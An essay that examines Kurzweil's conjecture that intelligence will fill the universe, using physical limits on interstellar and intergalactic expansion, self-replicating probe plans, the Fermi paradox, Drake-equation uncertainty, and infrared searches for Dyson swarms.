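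The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made a similar calculation for population in 1975. If the population kept growing at the rate of that time, 2 per cent a year, settlers would fill a region 50 parsecs (160 light-years) in radius by about the year 2500, and would then need to travel at the speed of light to keep up with the growth. Using the slower growth of recent years, Mullan and Haqq-Misra get a radius of 70 to 100 parsecs.

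Researchers call this limit the "light cage", and some have suggested that a civilisation accustomed to growth would collapse on reaching it. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that this confuses how fast a population grows with how fast it spreads. Early humans spread into new land by forming more tribes, whether or not each tribe lived sustainably. The objection seems right to me in substance, because a frontier can keep moving long after growth behind it has stopped being exponential.

 

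A civilisation whose need for matter grew exponentially would soon need more than it could reach, even if it spread across the galaxy at the speed of light. The Milky Way has roughly 250 billion stars. If the need grew a thousandfold per decade, a civilisation that had used up one star's worth of matter would need all the others 38 years later, but light from the Sun takes about 75,000 years to reach the far edge of the disc.

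### The universe in 300 years

Kurzweil's 2002 conjecture that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years confuses a growth factor with an amount of memory. His calculation uses 10^90 as the growth in computing over thirty decades, at a thousandfold per decade, but Lloyd's 10^90 is an estimate of the universe's memory. Kurzweil put the capacity of all machines in 2002 at millions of times less than humanity's 10^26 calculations per second (cps), or about 10^20 cps. Multiplying that by 10^90 gives 10^110 cps, which exceeds Lloyd's maximum speed for all the matter in the universe, about 10^102 operations per second. But growth at this rate would reach Lloyd's maximum in 273 years, so the confusion changes the date by less than three decades.

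Distance is the main obstacle. Kurzweil expected expansion beyond the solar system to begin within 200 years. If it took that long, 100 years would remain in the conjecture's timeline, and expansion at the speed of light would reach about 17,000 of the roughly 5 × 10^22 stars in the visible universe. The conjecture therefore requires a way around the speed of light, as Kurzweil acknowledged.

Kurzweil also acknowledged that quantum entanglement does not provide a way to send messages faster than light. Someone who measures one of two entangled particles can predict the result of a matching measurement on the other, however far away it is. But the results are random and nobody can choose them, so they cannot carry a message.

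Under special relativity, nothing can overtake light in its own neighbourhood, but under general relativity, space itself can bend and stretch. As daviddarling.info's *light barrier* explains, this could allow wormholes, which would join distant places by a short tunnel, and the Alcubierre warp drive, which would move a bubble of space. But in the standard theory, a wormhole that travellers could cross would need negative energy to hold it open. Physicists know of negative energy only in minute amounts, and nobody has observed a wormhole.

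Such shortcuts could also allow an effect to come before its cause. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so a network of faster-than-light links could deliver a message before its sender wrote it. Many physicists suspect that such links are impossible for this reason, though nobody has proved it. Kurzweil argues that a sufficiently intelligent civilisation will find any shortcut that exists, which may be true, but greater intelligence does not make a shortcut more likely to exist.

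### How fast it is worth travelling

Even below the speed of light, there is little reason to travel as fast as Kurzweil expects. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light takes about eleven times as much energy, but on a journey of 75,000 light-years it saves only 750 years out of nearly 76,000.

Much slower probes could still fill the galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. At a tenth of the speed of light, a direct flight to the far edge would take 750,000 years, less than 0.01 per cent of the galaxy's age. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes to fill the galaxy. These probes, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, would build copies of themselves from material they found on arrival, so the home system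 would have to build only the first generation.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send such probes to other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task. The power comes from a Dyson swarm, which takes 31 years to build from Mercury's material in their model.

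The payload is a replicator with a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself.

Rockets are a very inefficient way to reach such speeds, so a fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils, accelerates the probe. The probe still needs a rocket to stop, and its launch mass rises exponentially with the speed it has to lose. This is why probes with less efficient rockets travel more slowly in the table. The last column shows how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy for all the launches if it captured a third of the Sun's output and the launcher lost half of that.

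| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

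A probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it relative to the galaxies it passes, so it suits only the most distant targets. With the 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

The plan needs few resources partly because the probes fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. Each replicator that arrives builds its own swarm and launches probes at the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes are enough to reach every star.

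### Dust, fuel and copying errors

A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit a dust grain of about 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive hitting anything smaller. A probe with cross-section A that travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume should meet dAρ of them on average, so the civilisation has to launch about e^(dAρ) probes for one to arrive. For the most distant galaxies this comes to 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40.

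Small errors in the estimate of dust greatly change the number of probes needed, because dust appears in the exponent. With ten times as much dust, a single arrival at the greatest distance would take about 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg write that it would then be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of neighbours. Their own formula, however, implies that the same 40 probes per galaxy would reach a tenth as far, about 1.3 billion light-years, a range that still contains some four million galaxies.

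The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is a problem for the heavier probes, because 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod 18 kilometres long. A rod with 100 times the cross-section would be only 180 metres long, but the formula would then require about 130 probes for each of the most distant galaxies instead of two, unless shielding helped.

The probe's mass is just as sensitive to fuel efficiency. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its uranium, the probe would have to be about 300 times as heavy. A chain reaction also needs at least several hundred grams of uranium, and a probe with a 30-gram payload would have less than that left while still moving at about a tenth of the speed of light. A much heavier replicator would avoid this problem, and a magnetic sail that brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field might too.

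None of these problems rules out the plan, because it uses so little of the available energy. Launching fission probes 300 times as heavy would take about six days of the swarm's output instead of half an hour. The replicator is a bigger uncertainty, because the probe would have to start on a bare asteroid, whereas an acorn grows in soil, air and water that living things have shaped for hundreds of millions of years.

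Copying might also go wrong. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) presents a simple model in which each generation of probes works slightly less well than the one before and takes longer to reproduce. Replication fails after 45 generations, and the expansion never gets beyond 225 light-years. This would be a serious obstacle for probes that hop between neighbouring stars, but not for a plan with two or three generations. The model also assumes that errors are never corrected, but probes could correct them by carrying several copies of their instructions and comparing them.

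Dust is much thicker between the stars of a galaxy than between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching at such speeds directly from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggest staging points outside the galaxy. Within the galaxy, it makes sense to travel more slowly, which also makes braking far easier.

### How far expansion can go

Beyond the galaxy, speed also determines which galaxies a probe can ever reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and it is carrying distant galaxies away too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. A light signal sent today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years, fewer than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can observe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies now within 13.3 billion light-years, while probes at half the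 speed of light could reach only those within 4 billion. If the universe were not expanding, the slower probes would reach the same galaxies later, but because it is, they would never reach most of them.

This limits growth even for a civilisation that expands forever. The 4.1 billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach hold roughly 10^21 stars. At Kurzweil's growth rate of a thousandfold per decade, the civilisation would use up all these stars 70 years after using up the solar system, but the probes would need billions of years to reach them. These limits assume that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakens, more galaxies will come within reach.

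A civilisation need not hurry, however. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, so a civilisation that waited a million years would lose only 0.02 per cent of them.

An early start can make up for low speed, because galaxies used to be closer together. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) modelled machines that spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could first set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If one galaxy in a million had launched them, they would have filled half the universe by now.

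### Reasons to stay at home

A civilisation able to expand might not want to. In 2002 Kurzweil said that it will want "ever-greater horizons", because that is the nature of intelligence. But in the 2001 essay he wrote that a civilisation able to visit Earth would have no unmet material needs and would value only knowledge. Such a civilisation could satisfy its curiosity with a few probes in each star system, without converting every planet into computers.

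In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart argues instead that a universal process of development guides every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". His evidence is a trend he calls STEM compression, in which complex systems tend to do more with less space, time, energy and matter, as Vidal (2008) explains in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*. Smart compares the process to the growth of an embryo, and a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) describes civilisations that remain in ordinary space as rare "developmental failures".

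The trend is real in computing, but greater efficiency has not reduced the total resources that computers use. Data centres consume more electricity every year even though each calculation takes less. Inward growth also ends at the physical limits of matter, and a civilisation that wanted to keep growing would then have to expand outward. The comparison with embryos is weak too. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on a long line of ancestors, and nobody has evidence of a similar history for civilisations.

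Delay is a better reason not to expand. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, during which a computer that switches a trillion times per second completes over 10^20 steps. Computers there could not usefully help with thinking here, so expansion would create new civilisations but add little to the intelligence of the original one. At cosmological scale, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if the frontier moves faster than 26 per cent of the speed of light, most of the civilisation's final volume can never send a signal home.

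A civilisation might also consider expansion dangerous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts how the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that uncontrolled replicators could infect the galaxy and suggested that advanced civilisations might avoid building them. The paper replies that machines could expand without replicating uncontrollably.

### Whether one group is enough

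Even if all these reasons persuaded most of a civilisation, a single group that disagreed could still expand by launching probes. Kipping cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for overlooking this. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that some groups might want to leave to spread what they value, escape a dominant power, or protect themselves against war and nearby exploding stars. A government might also send out "police probes" to stop others from escaping, and so fill the universe without wanting to use it.

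Intelligence may spread across the galaxy even if no one aims for large-scale expansion. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which the inhabitants of each planet try only to keep a few inhabited neighbours within 30 light-years, so that they can exchange information. Because stars drift apart, each planet's inhabitants found a new settlement every 100,000 years. The random motion of the stars then carries settlements through nearly the whole galaxy in about a billion years.

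Even a small group would have enough energy to launch probes. One fission probe needs about eight millionths of a second of the swarm's output, so a group that controlled a millionth of the swarm could launch one every eight seconds. But a launcher for fast probes would be hard to hide, because it would have to be about 14 million kilometres long to bring a probe to half the speed of light at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity. At the same acceleration, a launcher about 4,600 kilometres long could bring probes to 1 per cent of the speed of light, and they could still cross the galaxy in under eight million years. A government that wanted to prevent departures would therefore have to keep watching for slow probes as well as fast ones.

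The group that wants to leave is more likely to succeed the more time it has. If the chance of a successful launch were one in a million each year, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent over a million years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten million. The calculation fails if a government can make its ban permanent, perhaps by handing enforcement to machines that never change their goals. It also doesn't support Kurzweil's timetable, because at those odds the chance of a launch within 200 years is only 0.02 per cent.

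## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

If a single group can start expanding across the galaxy, some older civilisation should have done so long ago, but astronomers have found no sign of one. Kurzweil concludes that humanity is probably the first technological civilisation. The lack of evidence could also mean that civilisations do not expand in the way he expects.

### Kurzweil's argument

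Kurzweil set out the argument in the 2001 essay under the heading "Why SETI Will Fail". SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, then consisted mainly of listening for radio signals. Its supporters reasoned that with so many stars, even very unlikely events must have produced many civilisations, and Kurzweil had until recently agreed with them. His argument against this view has five steps:

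1. If civilisations are common, they arose at very different times over millions or billions of years. Many are therefore far ahead of us, and hardly any are ahead by only a few decades.
2. Within two centuries of inventing radio, a civilisation can transmit with the power of a "Type II" civilisation, one that commands the energy of a star. Within a few centuries of developing computers, it saturates its surroundings and expands at close to the speed of light.
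3. Millions of civilisations should therefore have transformed their parts of the universe by now.
4. We see no trace of them.
5. So they probably do not exist, and "we are in the lead".

The timetable in the second step matters less than it seems, because a civilisation with a billion-year head start would have had plenty of time to expand even if it had taken a million years to begin. The absence of visible civilisations therefore can't support Kurzweil's claim that saturation takes only about two centuries.

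The radio evidence was also weaker than Kurzweil suggested. He wrote that SETI had "thoroughly searched" every star system within ten million light-years for Type II transmitters, but he also reported the astronomer Seth Shostak's comment that the most sensitive search had covered only 500 star systems. The solar system is better evidence, because an intelligence that converted all the matter it met would have converted the Earth.

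Kurzweil considers two ways advanced civilisations might exist unnoticed. They might be hiding, but in the 2002 talk he found it unlikely that millions of civilisations had all chosen to. Or they might be so distant that their light has not reached us. He replies that SETI would fail in that case too. That is true, but humanity would then be first only in the region we can see.

### Hart and Tipler

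Two scientists had made similar arguments decades earlier. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart started from what he called "Fact A", that no beings from elsewhere are on Earth now. He calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy within a few million years. He argued that a motive, such as a lack of interest in travel, could explain their absence only if it applied to every civilisation throughout its history. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made the case with self-replicating probes instead of settlers. Both concluded that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy.

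Kurzweil expects every civilisation that develops computers to expand, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs. Hart and Tipler's arguments require only one civilisation to do so.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* extends Hart's argument from territory to energy. If old civilisations use energy on the scale of a galaxy, their waste heat should be detectable from far away, so astronomers can look for the equivalent of Fact A in other galaxies.

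### How silence changes the odds

Kurzweil's conclusion depends on the claims that civilisations are common and that they expand in a way we would notice. We see no other civilisations, so at least one of these claims is false, but their absence doesn't show which one.

Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to each of two claims, that civilisations are common and that they expand, and treats the claims as independent. The four combinations of true and false then start at 25 per cent each. For simplicity, assume that we would certainly see other civilisations if both claims were true and would certainly see none otherwise. Seeing none rules out the combination in which both are true and leaves the other three at one third each. The chance that civilisations are rare rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and the chance that they expand falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

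The next table gives the results for other starting beliefs.

| Common, before | Expand, before | Rare, after | Expand, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 91% |

Someone who starts out confident both that civilisations are common and that they expand, as Kurzweil apparently did, ends up almost evenly divided between the two claims. To reach his conclusion, a person has to start out much surer that civilisations expand than that they are common. Belief in expansion falls in every row of the table, so Kurzweil cannot use the silence as evidence for expansion.

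The civilisations that "do not expand" in this example may have destroyed themselves, stayed at home or expanded unobtrusively. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* favours the last explanation. If that explanation is right, an empty-looking sky shows only that conspicuous civilisations are rare. The paper also mentions a proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts, which could reveal visitors that left no other trace.

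### How rare civilisations might be

The starting belief that civilisations are common usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. fl is the fraction of these planets that develop life, fi the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligent species, and fc the fraction of those species that become detectable. L is the number of years for which they remain detectable.

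People usually estimate the number of civilisations by entering one best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses an invented example to show how misleading this can be. Nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

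The real uncertainty is far larger, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues centred their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their calculation gave an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but a 52 per cent chance of fewer than one and a 38 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

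The failure to detect other civilisations raises these figures, but how much depends on the evidence used. An unsuccessful search of 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only to 53 per cent, while the absence of interstellar settlers raises it to 99.6 per cent. The settlement formula in the paper's main text would give only about 60 per cent, though the paper refers to alternative models in a supplement. If there were a one in five chance that we would fail to recognise settlers, the 99.6 per cent would fall to roughly 83 per cent.

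The model's result depends mostly on the enormous uncertainty about life's origin. If the standard deviation were five orders of magnitude instead of 50, the model would give about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and about a 1 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues also tried a method that avoids choosing this number, by randomly recombining values that other researchers had published for each factor. It gave 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe. It is therefore plausible on either method that we are alone in the galaxy, but much less certain that we are alone in the observable universe.

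This is the best defence of Kurzweil's position. If the starting chance that civilisations are common is nearer 50 than 90 per cent, someone confident that civilisations expand can see no sign of them without losing much of that confidence. This defence also makes their absence less ominous, because in the model the absence of settlers lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of about 10^37 but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations are likely to last.

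### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that captures starlight must eventually release the same energy as heat. A Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would have a temperature of around 300 kelvin and glow mainly in the infrared. NASA's WISE telescope mapped the whole sky at suitable wavelengths, though not very sharply.

Astronomers in Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, combined these maps with measurements of stars from the Gaia satellite. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many stars could have swarms, and *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual candidates. For whole galaxies, the main limits come from a later part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* and from *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures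 in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026).

| Search | Sample | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suazo and colleagues, 2022 | 270,000 stars within 330 light-years | Swarms at 300 kelvin that capture 90% of the star's light | Fewer than 1 in 50,000 stars fit |
| Suazo and colleagues, 2022 | 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years | Same | Fewer than about 1 in 1,250 fit |
| Suazo and colleagues, 2024 | 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years | Swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin that capture at least 10% | Seven candidates |
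| *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* | About 100,000 galaxies | Use of more than 85% of a galaxy's starlight | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | Heat at 300 kelvin equal to 21% of the Milky Way's starlight | At most 1 in 6,200 |

The limits for stars are maximum figures, because dust can produce the same infrared glow. The seven candidates were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. They gave off excess infrared light that Suazo and colleagues could not easily explain by natural causes. If swarms were responsible, they would capture between 7 and 17 per cent of the stars' light.

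Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a further *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars were ordinary and showed no signs of the youth that usually goes with thick discs of dust. For at least three of the candidates, the excess infrared light came from galaxies far behind the star. Radio observations had already traced the excess from one, candidate G, to a background galaxy. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine candidates D and E. The images showed the infrared light coming from galaxies about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) to the side of each star, whereas a swarm would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two. The spectra placed these galaxies billions of light-years away.

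*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence of background sources for B and C and suggestive evidence for A. Older images show no likely contaminant for F, the remaining candidate, but they showed no clear one for D or E either, so this probably doesn't set F apart.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a small share of the candidates. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies close enough to a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this to the 200,000 or so stars that WISE had detected at both of its longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same chance to all five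 million stars gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because some of the galaxies would show up in other images, but it explains how chance alignments could account for every candidate.

The star searches could also miss much of what Kurzweil predicts. A swarm that captured 99 per cent of its star's light would make the star a hundred times dimmer, and Gaia might not detect the star. Earlier searches for complete swarms used a satellite catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources and found no strong candidates. Computers colder than 100 kelvin would glow at wavelengths too long for WISE to detect. A civilisation with nearly reversible computers could also compute a great deal while capturing little starlight, so it would give off little heat for the searches to find.

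### Whole galaxies

The galaxy searches are a better test of expansion because each galaxy contains billions of stars around which a civilisation could have begun. A civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light could fill its galaxy in roughly 100,000 years, so astronomers would rarely see one partway through. But they would miss a civilisation that stopped expanding early, because using every star within 1,000 light-years of its home would capture only about 0.005 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours.

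The Ĝ limit of 85 per cent would drop to 50 per cent if the heat from the 50 most suspicious galaxies all turned out to be natural. Huang and colleagues give a much tighter limit, but their method cannot identify a civilisation because it assumes that there were no detections. They count the galaxies whose infrared light is too faint to hide a given amount of waste heat. At the 21 per cent level, about 1,000 of the 19,617 galaxies were too bright in the infrared to count. Natural dust probably explains their brightness, but the method does not test this.

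Huang and colleagues had also removed galaxies that looked as if they contained an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and they acknowledge that a galaxy full of Dyson swarms could look similar. This and other checks removed about one in eight galaxies from the original list. The study therefore shows that most nearby galaxies do not use energy on this scale, but its limit on the exceptions is reliable only if the removed galaxies' heat is natural.

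### Expanding civilisations beyond view

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors accept that civilisations can expand fast but conclude that humanity is probably not alone. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they call civilisations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" begins with the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. If intelligence requires several unlikely evolutionary steps in sequence, the chance that a planet has completed n of them grows roughly as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce intelligence. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Loud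 civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, would explain why we are here now. Once they fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise on an untouched planet, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must arise before then.

The model suggests that loud civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. We would not see them because their light arrives only shortly before they do. If one started a billion light-years away and expanded at 99 per cent of the speed of light, its first light would reach us about ten million years before its frontier, ignoring the expansion of space. If it expanded at half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years. The closer distant civilisations come to the speed Kurzweil predicts, the less our failure to see them counts as evidence against their existence.

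Quiet civilisations could outnumber loud ones, but not by enough to help SETI much. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become loud.

The argument's main weakness is its premise that humans appeared unusually early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are poor places for complex life, that premise is wrong, and loud civilisations are not needed to explain when we appeared.

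### Waiting for a colder universe

Advanced civilisations might also be saving their energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed this "aestivation hypothesis" in 2017, naming it after the way some animals lie dormant in hot weather. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and the expansion of the universe is cooling the background into which computers release their heat. A civilisation that waited until the distant future could erase up to about 10^30 times as many bits with the same energy.

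In a 2019 reply, the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, with Hanson, argued that this calculation wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the cosmic background. The universe today is full of matter far from its maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer unwanted information to that matter. Ideally, each bit erased uses up one bit of the matter's remaining order. This ratio does not improve as the universe cools, so a civilisation gains nothing by delaying its computation.

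The rebuttal removes the main reason for waiting, though a civilisation might still stay quiet for another reason. A civilisation would also have a reason to act early, because stars are using up fuel it could save.

### Is it surprising to be first?

Kurzweil accepts that it seems extremely unlikely that humanity would be the first civilisation among so many planets. He answers with the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can find themselves only where conditions allow observers to exist. He argues that the laws of physics also seem improbably suited to life, but nobody would be here to notice if they were not. In the same way, he says, we are here to notice that we are first.

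The comparison does not work as it stands, because observers need suitable laws of physics but do not need to be first. The second or thousandth civilisation could also look at the sky, and it might find that others had come before it. An outcome can also be surprising even when the observer had to be alive to see it. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other outcome, but still has good reason to ask why they missed.

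Kurzweil's expansion premise can repair the argument. If the first civilisation in a region uses all the matter there, no second one can arise, so every new civilisation finds that it is the first. But this weakens his use of the silence, because new civilisations would see an empty neighbourhood whether civilisations were rare or common, and could not tell which from that alone.

The date at which we appeared still provides some evidence. Suppose that, if nothing interfered, a galaxy would produce 1,000 civilisations at random times over ten billion years. The first would typically appear after about ten million years, and if it expanded, it would prevent the others from arising. Hardly any civilisation would then find its galaxy empty after billions of years, as we do. This supports Kurzweil's view that expanding civilisations are rare, although the evidence is weaker if most planets became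 suitable for complex life only recently.

The rarity of civilisations also explains why we are first, without the anthropic principle. Kurzweil finds this surprising because he still assumes that billions of trillions of planets had a reasonable chance of producing a civilisation. If the chance is so small that only one civilisation has arisen in the observable universe, it must be the first.
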